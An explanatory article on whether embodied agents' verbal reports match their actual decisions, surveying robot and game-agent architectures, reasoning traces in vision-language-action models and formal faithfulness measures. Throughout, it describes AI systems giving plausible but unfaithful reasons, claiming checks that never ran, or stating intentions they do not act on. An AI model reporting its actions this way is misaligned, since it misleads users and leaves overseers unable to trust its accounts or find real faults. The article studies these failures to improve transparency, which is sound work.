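# Do embodied agents report their own decisions faithfully when deciding and wording are separate?

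## Decisions, reports and what makes a report faithful

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts through a body. The body can be physical, as with a household robot or a self-driving car, or simulated, as with a character in a virtual world. Many such agents also produce reports, which are sentences about what they are doing, did or will do, and why. In many agents, one component chooses the action and another produces the report, an arrangement that does not by itself ensure that the two agree. A report is faithful if it matches the decision the agent actually made and the factors that produced it.

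In an invented case, a woman asks her kitchen robot for a cup. A red cup is at the back of a deep shelf and a blue one is at the front. The robot can't reach the red cup, so it fetches the blue one. As it hands her the cup, it says, "I brought the blue one because you like blue." She does like blue, but her taste did not affect its choice. If the cups had been swapped, the robot would have brought the red one.

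### The parts of the agent

The decision component is the part of the robot that selects the action. Suppose it is a short program that takes the cups the camera has found, measures how far each one is from the arm's shoulder joint, discards any more than 80 centimetres away, and picks the nearest of those left. The red cup is at 95 centimetres and the blue one at 60, so the program picks blue. If the robot stores what the program did, it has a decision record: the option chosen (the blue cup), the inputs (the two distances), the rule that decided the choice (discard anything beyond 80 centimetres) and the status of the decision (selected, under way, completed or failed). Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, also want the agent's memory to hold the alternatives it considered and the reasons for preferring one to another, so that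 it can answer questions about them afterwards.

The language component turns content into sentences. Today it is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage in a likely way. A designer can give the model a content specification, a structured message that fixes what the sentence must convey before the model words it. For the cup, it might contain an action (fetch), an object (blue cup) and a reason (red cup out of reach). In the invented case, the model received no reason, only the fact that the robot had fetched the blue cup and a household profile listing blue as the woman's favourite colour. It completed the sentence with the kind of reason people often give. The result is a rationalisation, a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

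Few modern robots decide by a rule as simple as the 80-centimetre one. Roboticists use the word policy for anything that maps inputs to actions, and Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists the robot's state, its sensor data and its instructions among those inputs. The cup program is a policy in this wide sense. More often the word means a learned policy, a neural network that has learned the mapping from examples, such as recordings of people steering the arm by remote control. Such a network may have learned something that works like a distance rule, but an engineer can't look it up in the code. The engineer can still log the inputs and the chosen action, but the log won't include the reason for the choice.

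The learned policies that matter most for this subject are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output robot or vehicle actions. The term dates from RT-2, a model Google announced in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2 to the arrival of GPT-3 in language modelling. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output actions alongside text or instead of it. One network can therefore serve as both the decision component and the language component, but its words and motor commands are still separate outputs, and the computation behind the words need not be the one behind the commands.

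Some VLAs write text before they act, and their developers present this text, called a reasoning trace, as the reasoning behind the action. For the cup, the trace might read, "The user wants a cup. The blue cup is at the front of the shelf. Move the gripper to the blue cup." *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a model for Google DeepMind's robots that works this way. Given a long task such as sorting clothes, the model first writes short steps, such as moving the gripper left, closer to the clothes, and then maps each step to movements.

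### Four properties of a report

The sentence about liking blue is not faithful, although it has three other good properties. The reason it gives is true, since the woman does like blue. It is plausible, meaning that a listener would find it convincing. It also has text-action consistency, meaning that the words agree in meaning with the action, since the robot says it brought the blue cup and it did. Because these three properties occur together here, changing the sentence helps to show how little each one guarantees.

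Suppose the robot says, "I brought the blue one because the red one is cracked." The red cup does have a hairline crack, but the camera cannot see it, and the program has no rule about cracks. The reason is true, and a sensible person might have acted on it, but the robot did not. A definition by Camburu, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, also distinguishes giving correct grounds for an answer from describing how the model arrived at it.

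If the kitchen robot says, "I brought the blue one because the red one is in the dishwasher," a guest in the next room has no reason to doubt it. The sentence convinces him even though it is both false and unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judges cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The judges measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is close to the kitchen robot. A separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, learns to produce similar ones, with no guarantee that they match the model's decision.

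A report can be consistent with a robot's action and still give a false reason for it. If a robot brings the blue cup on a Thursday and says, "I brought the blue one because it is Tuesday," it has still named the right cup. A check for text-action consistency would catch a robot that picked the blue cup and claimed to have picked the red one, but it does not test the stated reason. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore treat agreement between reasoning and action as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

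A report can also be faithful without being true or plausible. Suppose the camera misjudged the depth of the shelf and the red cup was really at 75 centimetres, within reach. "The red one was out of reach" is then false, but it is faithful to the decision because the program rejected the cup based on the wrong measurement. This report is useful to whoever has to fix the robot because it directs them to the camera. Or suppose a learned policy chose one of two reachable cups because its predicted grip quality was 0.71 and the other's was 0.69. A report of those figures could be entirely faithful without helping the woman understand the choice.

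One way to find out which factor influenced the robot's choice is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed to see what depends on it. When the favourite colour in the household profile is changed to red, the robot still brings the blue cup. When the profile is left alone and the red cup is moved to 50 centimetres, the robot brings the red one. Its choice therefore depended on distance rather than the favourite colour. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the factors an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were.

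Faithfulness is harder to judge when several factors affect a decision. Suppose there is also a green cup next to the blue one, and the program has a further rule that favours the woman's preferred colour among the cups within reach. Reach now explains why she did not get the red cup, and colour explains why she did not get the green one. "Because you like blue" is a faithful answer to "why not the green one?" but not to "why not the red one?" As an answer to a plain "why?", it is about half right because it leaves out reach. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as yes or no, since any explanation is an approximation that loses some of the process it describes.

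### What was decided, why, and whether it happened

Reports also differ in subject, which affects how they can be checked. Langley and colleagues list these as separate abilities: explaining the choices made in planning, reporting the actions executed, and explaining how events diverged from the plan. For the kitchen robot, it is enough to distinguish what it decided, why it decided that, and whether it carried the decision out.

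The report "I chose the blue cup" is the easiest to check, because someone only has to compare it with the option stored in the decision record and see whether they match.

A report that gives a reason, such as "I chose it because the red one was out of reach", is harder to check. The record can be used to check the reason only if it contains the rule that produced the decision and the program actually runs on that rule. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a case where both conditions are meant to hold. A rover in a nuclear waste store is driving to waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, a separate explainer can answer from stored information: the sensor reading, the belief that the decision component formed from it, and the resulting change of plan.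 A learned policy may have no such rule to store, so a tester has to intervene on the inputs or work out the right answer independently.

Some of these questions concern things the agent has not done. An inspector might ask the rover why it cannot go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum of waste. Because there is no past decision to look up, Luckcuck and colleagues propose that the explainer have the decision component evaluate the instruction as a dry run and then report what blocked it.

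Whether "I have put the blue cup on the table" is true depends on what happened to the cup, not on what the robot chose or why. The cup may have slipped. To check the sentence, someone has to look at the table, or the robot needs a camera or a pressure sensor in its gripper that can confirm the delivery. A status entry in the decision record helps only if the robot updates it from such evidence. If the entry still reads "selected" and the language component writes in the past tense, the report presents a planned action as a completed one.

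Execution errors also complicate text-action consistency. If the program selects the blue cup but the gripper picks up the green one by mistake, the report "I chose the blue cup" is faithful to the decision but doesn't match the cup in the woman's hand. Comparing a report with the visible action can show whether the report is faithful only when the robot did what its decision component selected.

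### Reports after the decision and traces before the action

The robot spoke about the blue cup after choosing it, so what it said cannot have influenced the choice. To judge a report like this, we need to know what information the language component received. If it received the decision record, it could have passed on the real reason, but if it received only the action, it had to guess the reason and could have been right only by luck.

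A reasoning trace comes before the action, so it can influence the action, but it may not. Suppose two VLAs, with both cups now within easy reach, write the same trace, "The user likes blue; take the blue cup." A person reading the screen would see no difference between them. An engineer then pauses each robot and changes "blue cup" to "red cup" in the text. One robot reaches for the red cup. The other still reaches for the blue cup, because its network computes movements from the camera image and doesn't use the words. Foutter and colleagues call this second kind of trace a post-hoc rationalisation, even though it is written before the action.

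Even the robot that followed the edit has passed only part of the test. The engineer changed the line that names the cup, but the line that gives the reason might have no effect. In that case, changing "likes blue" to "likes red" would alter neither the rest of the trace nor the movement. The last line of a trace can therefore determine how the arm moves even if the trace gives the wrong reason for that line.

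Foutter and colleagues also separate functional reasoning, which improves the agent's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the action. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the same model, Parada (2025) says that the model's ability to explain its thinking makes its decisions more transparent. The Gemini Robotics Team write that people can use the traces to inspect planned actions and predict the next steps. A trace that agrees with the robot's actions is enough to predict them, but it must also be faithful to explain why the robot acts as it does.

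### What people do with the reports

A wrong report about a cup does little harm, but it shows how a wrong reason can lead people to the wrong fix. If the robot tells the woman that her taste was the reason, she may say that she would like red today, and the robot will bring the blue cup again. Moving the red cup forward would have worked. A technician given the same explanation would check the preference settings and not the arm or the shelf. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* that a robot that cannot explain its rationale is harder to debug and to work with. A convincing wrong explanation is arguably worse for the technician, who would at least know to keep looking if there were no explanation.

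People also use explanations to assign blame, one of several purposes that *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Similarly, if a car reports that it braked late because a cyclist swerved, an investigator will start with the cyclist, even if the car's planner never registered the cyclist and the fault lies in the detection system.

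## How designers separate deciding from wording, and why

The kitchen robot's language component never received the distance rule, although the designer could have passed it along. Published designs differ mainly in what one component sends to the other. In some, the language component receives a complete message and only has to put it into words. In others, the language model produces text first and the arm acts on it. Papers and company announcements on these systems explain how the parts connect and often how well the robot does its tasks. They seldom measure whether the robot's sentences match its decisions, so they are good evidence of what the designers intended but weaker evidence of whether it worked.

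### Fixing the meaning before choosing the words

*Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems* (McShane and Leon, 2022) describes OntoAgent, a research architecture for agents that converse. OntoAgent strictly separates deciding from wording. A reasoning service first decides what the agent will express and whether to use language at all, since an agent with a body can also agree by nodding. If it chooses language, it builds a frame, which is a set of labelled slots with a value in each, and passes the frame to a generator. The frame is a content specification, like the one in the cup example, which listed an action, an object and a reason.

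Their example is a man fixing a painting to a wall. The frame has the heading FASTEN-18, which labels this particular event in the agent's memory, and it contains these slots:

| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| AGENT (who did it) | HUMAN-104 |
| THEME (what he fastened) | PICTURE-7 |
| DESTINATION | WALL-40 |
| DATE | 05.01.2021 |
| CLOCK-TIME | 09:02 |

The labels look like English words, but they stand for concepts, and the generator still has to find a word for each. Even the man's name is missing; the agent keeps it in a memory file on HUMAN-104, along with his gender and the other events he took part in.

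The generator searches a dictionary of about 30,000 word senses for every sense that expresses fastening. It finds "fix", with its synonyms "attach", "fasten" and "secure", along with "affix", "moor" and "skewer". Each sense has conditions on its use. "Moor" applies only to vessels, so the generator drops it. It also drops "skewer", which implies a skewer, because the frame lists no instrument. The generator checks nouns in the same way. "Landscape", "cityscape" and "graffiti" all name paintings, but each adds something about what the painting depicts or where it is, which the frame doesn't include. If the reasoning service had recorded that the painting depicts countryside, the generator would have favoured "landscape".

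Each remaining sense has its own grammatical requirements. "Secure", for example, needs "to" before the place where the thing ends up. The date determines the verb's tense, which here is the past. The choice of "a" or "the" depends on what the conversation has already mentioned, which gives "a painting" but "the wall". A separate program, SimpleNLG, then handles word forms and order, producing sentences such as "Tom secured a painting to the wall."

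The frame can also fix the tone. For a request, the reasoning service sets two values between 0 and 1, one for politeness and one for how easily the listener can refuse. The generator only looks for a phrase that fits these values. With both at 0.8, it can use "Could you please ...?" With both at 0, it produces a bare command with a swear word at the end.

This design would have kept the kitchen robot from producing the sentence about liking blue. The frame would have given reach as the reason, and the generator could not have added the woman's taste. But if the reasoning service had put the wrong reason into the frame, the generator would have worded that reason just as faithfully. FASTEN-18 does not address this second problem, because it records something Tom did and has no slot for a reason.

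McShane and Leon also developed the generator on frames that did not come from an agent's decisions, because existing applications were too narrow to supply enough frames that did. They ran ordinary English sentences through the agent's language-understanding software, removed the record of which words each sentence had used, and treated the resulting frames as if the reasoning service had produced them. This is a sensible way to work on wording, but it can't show whether a frame matches a decision.

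The 2022 prototype could turn simple inputs into a set of candidate sentences, but McShane and Leon had no results yet on how to choose the best one. They had hoped that a language model like GPT-3 could pick the most natural candidate, but they found no ready-made tool for this. Current models could probably do the ranking. Using them this way would also be safe, since a model that only chooses among approved sentences can't add a new reason.

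*Processing Natural Language About Ongoing Actions* (Doubleday, Trott and Feldman, 2016) describes an earlier example of this division, a simulated robot whose software has a "language side" and an "action side". When a user says "Robot1, move to the blue box!", the language side turns the sentence into a small structured file that names the action and its details. The action side unpacks the file, works out a route and moves the robot. Because the two sides run as separate processes, the user can redirect the robot to the green box while it is still heading to the blue one.

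Here the data travels from a person's words to the robot's movement, the opposite direction from OntoAgent's frame. However, the action side represents each action as a network of states, such as ongoing, suspended and done, and updates the state as the simulator moves the robot. A language component with access to that state could choose correctly between "I am moving to the blue box" and "I have moved to the blue box", as a truthful report would require.

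### One decision for speech and action

Video-game characters pose a different problem because they often have to talk and act at the same time. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) simulated societies of up to about a thousand language-model agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Each agent runs ten modules at once, including ones for memory, goals, talking and carrying out skills. The modules run at different speeds, so slow planning doesn't delay the response to a threat. They all read from and write to a shared store.

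Modules that run side by side can contradict one another. In the paper's example, an agent called Bob asks another agent, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's chat module makes its own call to a language model and answers "Sure thing!", while the module that picks her actions has chosen to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he never received. Each module's output is reasonable by itself, but the two outputs aren't based on a shared decision.

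The remedy is an architecture called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), in which a single module, the Cognitive Controller, makes all the high-level decisions. It reads a narrowed summary of the shared store, and the designers control what the summary includes. To make an agent sociable, for example, they can ensure that it always includes information from the social module. The controller then broadcasts its decision to the other modules, and this strongly conditions the modules that produce speech. If Abby's controller has decided to explore, her talk modules receive that decision before they answer Bob, and they should turn him down.

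This follows a pattern from older cognitive architectures, attempts to model a whole mind in software. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes one of them, LIDA, in which groups of small processes compete for a limited workspace and the winning content is broadcast to memory and action. The results of a broadcast also affect what enters the workspace later.

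The broadcast carries much less than OntoAgent's frame. Ahn and colleagues describe it as a high-level decision and don't mention the grounds for it. The talk modules, like all the others, can also read the shared store, and the design doesn't stop them from taking a reason from it. Abby might say, "No, I'm going exploring because we need wood." The action she states would match what she does, but the reason could be a rationalisation. PIANO's designers built it to achieve text-action consistency.

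Whether it solves that problem is still an open question. Ahn and colleagues ran ablations, in which researchers remove a component to see what changes. Agents collected an average of 17 different items in 30 minutes with the full architecture, and fewer without a module that compares the expected result of an action with the observed one. Agents without the social modules did not settle into distinct occupations. A baseline version kept only memory, skill execution and the controller. Every version included the controller, so these comparisons cannot show what it contributes. None of the experiments counted how often an agent's words and actions disagreed either, so the claim of better coherence rests on the logic of the design.

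The module that compares expected and observed results deals with a fault that a shared decision can't fix, because a false report can affect later decisions even if all of the agent's modules agree with one another. For example, an agent playing a villager, asked what it is eating, may answer "a bagel" when it is eating nothing. Later calls to the language model include that answer in their input, and the agent may stop looking for food because it appears to have some.

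### Language that directs the body

Robots with two levels put a language model earlier in the chain. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Physical Intelligence, uses one model to read the user's request and the camera images and write a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread". A second model, a VLA, turns the command into movements. The first model runs once a second and whenever the user speaks. This first model both decides each step of the task and handles the language.

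Suppose the robot is clearing a table and has picked up a bowl, and the user says, "That's not trash." The upper model receives this sentence with the current images. It writes a command to put the bowl down and can add speech, perhaps "Sorry, I'll leave it here." Software sends the speech to a synthesiser and removes it before passing the command to the lower model. The lower model receives the command, the images and the robot's joint positions, but not the user's complaint or the robot's apology. If the upper model wrote the same apology with a command to throw the bowl away, the lower model would receive only the command. The speech and the command will probably agree because the same model writes both, but the design includes no check that they do.

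The upper model also learned to speak from invented exchanges. Shi and colleagues recorded people steering the robots by remote control and cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds, with labels such as "pick up KitKat". They gave the images and the label to a large vision-language model, which invented a request that might have led to the skill ("Can you get me something sweet?") and a reply for the robot. Training on these exchanges taught the upper model what a helpful robot would plausibly say while picking up a KitKat, which is a good basis for conversation. When the robot is running, the user's request may well lead it to pick up the KitKat, but the training doesn't ensure that a reason in its reply is the one that led to the action.

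Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method on each task. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running scored the share of commands that fitted the user's request and the scene, and the share of objects that ended up in the right place, but not what the robot said aloud. Hi Robot's average score for commands was over 40 per cent higher than that of a setup with GPT-4o, a much larger general model, in the upper role.

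The written command is only one of the lower model's inputs, and the camera images might lead it to make a familiar movement whatever the command is. When an expert typed the commands, the lower model carried them out almost flawlessly, which suggests that it generally follows them. Still, a readable command records only what the upper level instructed the lower model to do.

Other robots pass data between the levels in a form that nobody can read. In Figure's *Helix*, a system for humanoid robots, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters takes in the images, the robot's posture and the user's instruction. It condenses what matters for the task into a single vector, a list of numbers, for the motor network. An engineer can store the vector but can't read a subgoal in it, such as "pick up one slice of bread". To describe its action in words, such a robot would need a further output,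 which could differ from what the vector encodes. A successor, Helix 02, has three layers that run at different speeds, and the top one still interprets the user's language, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*.

Google DeepMind's newest robot models, released in July 2026, also have two levels. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks to people, plans the steps of a task, coordinates with a separate VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the model's output, so ER 2 presumably uses text both to talk to people and to direct the VLA. Parada gives little detail about what passes between the two models, but writes that ER 2 can recognise when a task begins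 and ends. ER 2 could therefore base a report such as "I have put the cup on the table" on what it sees rather than on having given the order.

Google tests ER 2 in this supervising role. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a new benchmark that tests whether a model enforces safety limits, monitors the surroundings, judges whether a task is physically possible and asks a person when something is unclear. These tests measure the model's decisions, so a model could do well on all of them and still give a poor account of why it stopped the robot.

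Some designs use one model for both deciding and wording. Gemini Robotics 1.5, the previous generation's VLA, produces both its text and its movements from one network. Some agents go further and return a message and an action in the same output. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) compares this with a version in which the agent must choose between talking and acting. Two simulated household robots, each with its own language model, start in different rooms and must work together on tasks such as moving objects to a shelf. Only one of them can clean, fill or switch on objects.

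With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, silent pairs completed 70.6 per cent of the tasks. Pairs that had to use a turn for each message completed 52.9 per cent, and pairs that produced messages and actions together completed 41.2 per cent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint output, because in both talking versions a single model did the deciding and the wording, and the pairs with joint output sent about three and a half times as many messages.

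The content of the messages seems to matter more. In both versions, neither robot had yet seen roughly two thirds of the objects that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's software found in the messages. A few of these mentions may have been predictions. The software also missed many mentions in the joint version, most of them apparently of unseen objects, so the true share there is probably higher. Producing a message in the same step as an action did not limit the message to what the robots had seen.

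### An explainer added to a finished policy

When a robot already works and its owner wants explanations without retraining it, an engineer can add an outside explainer, a separate program that reports on a policy it had no part in. The information the explainer receives depends on what the policy makes available. The rover in the nuclear waste store keeps its beliefs and plans where its explainer can read them, so the explainer has information from the decision itself.

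An explainer can usually see only a learned policy's inputs and actions. Suppose a neural network replaces the kitchen robot's program, and the engineer has a log of 500 fetches, with the colour and distance of every cup and the one the robot chose. The explainer has to infer the reason for a choice from this log. One method is to fit a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that predicts the choices, and have a language model put the branch that matches the choice into words.

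If blue cups have always stood at the front of the shelf in this household, "Is it blue?" and "Is it the nearest?" predict the 500 choices equally well. The fitting procedure may settle on colour. The language model then receives "chosen because blue" and writes, "I brought this one because it is blue." The sentence matches its content specification, which matches the log, but the reason can still be wrong because the network may have been choosing by distance. More entries of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, so the engineer would have to put a red cup at the front and see what the robot does.

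In return, this arrangement is easy to adopt. The explainer sends nothing back to the policy, so it can't make the robot worse at fetching cups. It can also work with another company's policy, whose internals the engineer can't inspect. But because the connection is one-way, the policy behaves the same whether its explanations are right or wrong, so good performance at the task isn't evidence that the explainer is accurate.

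### The reasons for keeping the jobs apart

Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues (2026) make an argument about faithfulness itself in *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction*. They observe that in many agents, one generation step produces the deliberation, the choice of outside tool and the explanation. The explanation will therefore tend to fit the deliberation, which they grant looks attractive, but both are generated text, and neither has to match what the system retrieved, checked or enforced.

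An invented case from dietary advice shows the problem. An assistant robot writes in its deliberation, "Look up the recipe; no nuts found," and tells the user, "I checked, and there are no nuts in it." The two texts agree, but the log shows that the database query timed out and returned nothing. If a separate language component had to work from the query result, the designer could allow it to claim a check only when the query had returned a result. Belcamino and colleagues build their dietary assistant, JANUS, on this principle.

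The argument is strongest for steps that leave a trace outside the model, such as a database query or a motor command. It is weaker for explanations of why a neural network preferred one cup to another, because there is no log entry to check them against. Separation is also not enough by itself. Abby's chat and action modules were fully separate, which is how she came to promise a pickaxe she wasn't going to deliver. The recipe system protects the user by giving the language component the query result and not letting it go beyond that result. A designer could get part of the same protection from a single model by checking its explanation against the log before the robot speaks.

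*Project Sid* separates deciding from wording for a different reason. Ahn and colleagues write that producing speech and action in a single call would be a simple solution to the coherence problem, but they reject it because it doesn't scale to agents that must also control gaze, facial expression and individual body parts. For a robot with one arm and a loudspeaker, this reasoning would favour the single call. Belcamino and colleagues would still object, because a single call can make the explanation match the deliberation without making either match the log.

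Separation also makes it easier to tell which part of a robot failed. In the *Hi Robot* trials, the evaluator could read and judge each of the upper model's commands. The single-level policies produced no such text, so the evaluator had to guess their intent from the robot's movements. Because the lower model did so well on an expert's commands, Shi and colleagues could conclude that most failures came from the reasoning rather than the arm. This kind of audit covers only what passes between the two models, so it can show that the robot wrote "pick up the bowl" at the wrong moment but not why it did so.

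Much of the appeal is practical. With separate parts, a large model can interpret requests without also having to steer an arm many times a second, which it is too slow to do. Separate parts are also easier to replace. Shi and colleagues put their own model, GPT-4o and a human expert in the upper role in turn without changing the lower one, and McShane and Leon want one generator to serve many applications, each with its own reasoning. But a part that fits the interface may still do its job badly. GPT-4o, without training on the robots' data, sometimes labelled everything on the table a plate, and once told the robot to pick up "bermuda triangle".

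The two-level robot also did better at its tasks. When a user wanted only the yellowish things removed from a table, a single-level policy trained on the same data often went back to clearing everything, while the two-level robot reread the request at each step. Shi and colleagues suggest that one model could do both jobs at different moments, which would keep the benefit of a separate reasoning step. Better performance is therefore a reason to write the command before moving, but only a weak reason to put deciding and wording in different components.

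### The costs

A language component can faithfully report only what it receives. If the frame has no slot for a reason, or the broadcast contains only the chosen action, the reason is lost before any wording begins. OntoAgent's generator would then leave the reason out, because it rejects words that the frame doesn't support. A large language model that is asked "why?" without being given the reason is likely to supply one anyway, as the kitchen robot did. An interface that passes on little information is therefore riskier with the fluent models that designers now prefer.

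OntoAgent's caution requires a lot of labour. Besides the 30,000 word senses, it relies on about 9,000 concepts, each with dozens of properties, and its developers still call the dictionary far from comprehensive. To make the agent sound normal, they considered recording how common each synonym and phrase is, but they judged this too much work to do by hand and planned to collect the figures automatically from a large body of text. A language model makes nearly all of this work unnecessary, but it also removes the step at which "landscape" failed because nothing in the frame supported it.

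In two-level robots, each level can lack information about what the other can do. Shi and colleagues train their two models separately, and the upper one learns about the lower one's abilities only through the training examples, so it may announce that it will fetch a cup that the arm can't grip. The researchers propose telling the upper model how well the lower one completes each command. This would help with reports as well as plans, since a model told that the grip failed wouldn't have to guess whether the cup arrived.

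A mismatch can also arise because a spoken sentence lasts longer than the one second between the upper model's decisions. The robot can still be saying "I'm taking the plate" when a newer command has sent the arm towards a fork. The sentence was accurate when the model wrote it, but a listener who compares it with the moving arm will find a mismatch, and so will an automatic check that ignores when the model wrote each output.

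Finally, the line between content and wording is hard to draw. McShane and Leon point out that, in a working application, the choice to call something a bank, a building or just a thing belongs partly to the reasoning and partly to the generator. The same is true of reasons. If the kitchen robot's frame records that the red cup was at 95 centimetres and the limit was 80, the language component could write "I couldn't reach the red one" or "You put the red one too far back", which also fits the frame but blames the woman.

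## How a report can come apart from the decision

When the kitchen robot tells the woman that she put the red cup too far back, the fault arises at the last step, where the language component gives a correct message a bad wording. Faults can arise at other steps too. An agent that decides first and speaks afterwards works in this order:

decision → message → words

The message is the content specification, which the language component puts into words while the arm carries out the decision. The movement and the sentence start from the same decision but are produced separately, so either can go wrong without the other.

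### When the decision comes first

The message may omit the reason, as in the original cup case, where it contained only the action. A reason can also get lost in storage. JANUS, the dietary assistant that Belcamino and colleagues built, keeps a limited number of recent exchanges. When that limit is reached, it summarises the oldest ones into a core memory, and when the core memory is also full, it moves less important facts to an archive. If JANUS advised against a walnut cake on Monday because of a guest's allergy, and the summary keeps only "advised against walnut cake", the language component will have the decision on Friday but not the reason for it.

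A language model may then supply a reason from its training. According to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a model asked for an explanation returns text that is probable given its training data, without access to the process the text describes. People often turn down cake because it is too rich, so "it was too rich" is a likely sentence whatever happened on Monday. The model can also add a reason when the message already contains the right one. "I chose blue because the red cup was out of reach and because you like blue" is only half faithful, and the true reason probably makes the added one more convincing.

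Belcamino and colleagues write down a rule against such additions. They use the term evidence bundle, B, for the context from memory together with the results of any database queries. Every claim in an answer must have support in B or belong to a set of safe defaults, such as an admission of uncertainty:

Claims(answer) ⊆ Supported(B) ∪ SafeDefaults

A household profile in B would support "you like blue" but not "I chose it because you like blue", so anyone applying the rule has to check the "because" as a separate claim. The rule doesn't catch omissions, and shorter answers pass more easily because they make fewer claims. "I brought the blue cup" and "I'm not sure why" both satisfy it. Belcamino and colleagues present the rule as a target, so someone still has to test whether the system's sentences meet it.

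The decision record can also be out of date. Suppose the robot sets off for the blue cup, the woman slides the red one forward, and the decision component switches to red. If the software hasn't stored the new decision yet, the robot may say, "I'm bringing the blue one because the red one is out of reach." The stored data support both claims, but the robot has already dropped the decision it describes. JANUS resolves conflicts in its memory with rules such as preferring a person's latest explicit correction to older facts, but that rule helps only if someone has made a correction.

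A report that draws on archived memory can also give the reason for a different decision. When recent memory isn't enough to answer a question, JANUS retrieves a fixed number of archived entries that are closest in meaning to the question. In a kitchen robot with this kind of memory, "Why did you bring the blue cup?" would be about equally close to every entry about fetching a blue cup, so the robot could answer with its reason from an earlier occasion.

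Finally, the robot can do something other than what it decided, as when its gripper closes on a green cup by mistake. If the language component works from the camera image, it may say, "I brought the green one because it was the cleanest." The report is right about which cup the woman is holding, but the robot never decided to bring that cup, so there was no reason to report.

### When the text comes first

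A reasoning trace needs a different description because its words come between the input and the action. Foutter and colleagues describe this arrangement for a driving policy. The observation, *o*, is the camera images and the car's own state. The trace has three steps: a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification for the move (*z*₂) and a label for the manoeuvre (*z*₃), such as "yield" for the speed and "lane keeping" for the steering. The action, *a*, is a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds. At roadworks, the three steps might be "a cone stands on the right of the lane", "moving left leaves room to pass it" and "nudge left", and the action might be a path that bends left.

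Any policy that writes such a trace produces text and action with this probability, where *p*(*x* | *y*) means the probability of *x* given *y*:

*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *o*) · *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁, *o*) · *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₁, *z*₂, *o*) · *p*(*a* | *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃, *o*)

The observation appears in every factor, including the last. The network can therefore compute the path from the image and ignore the text. In a faithful policy, Foutter and colleagues propose, each step depends only on the one before it:

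*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *o*) · *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) · *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₂) · *p*(*a* | *z*₃)

Now the image can affect the path only through the words. This works only if each step carries forward everything relevant to the task, which Foutter and colleagues call a strong assumption. The label "lane keeping" doesn't describe the curve of the road, so a real car would also need the image. A more practical version would use the image to set the details of a manoeuvre but not to override the choice of manoeuvre.

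They define mechanistic faithfulness by what happens when someone intervenes on the trace. The notation do(*z*ₖ = *z*′ₖ) means that a tester overwrites step *k* with a different text, whatever the policy would have written there. The policy is mechanistically faithful if the rest of the trace and the action then follow from the new text:

*p*(*a* | do(*z*ₖ = *z*′ₖ), *o*, earlier steps) = the average of *p*(*a* | *z*₃) over the continuations that *z*′ₖ leads to

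If the tester replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the agent must not be able to recover the original path from the image. If the tester deletes the cone from the scene description, the justification, the label and the path should all change.

Testing this for every step of every trace takes a lot of work, so Foutter and colleagues also define behavioural faithfulness, which a tester can judge from the traces and actions alone. Rahman et al. (2026) use the term "behavioural" differently in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*. Their measure includes changing the visual evidence to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

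The behavioural measure of Foutter and colleagues is trace consistency. For two elements *u* and *v* of the chain, *R*(*u*, *v*) is 1 if the later one agrees in meaning with the earlier one and 0 if it does not. Trace consistency is the product of five such checks:

*F* = *R*(*o*, *z*₁) · *R*(*z*₁, *z*₂) · *R*(*z*₂, *z*₃) · *R*(*z*₃, *a*) · *R*(*z*₂, *a*)

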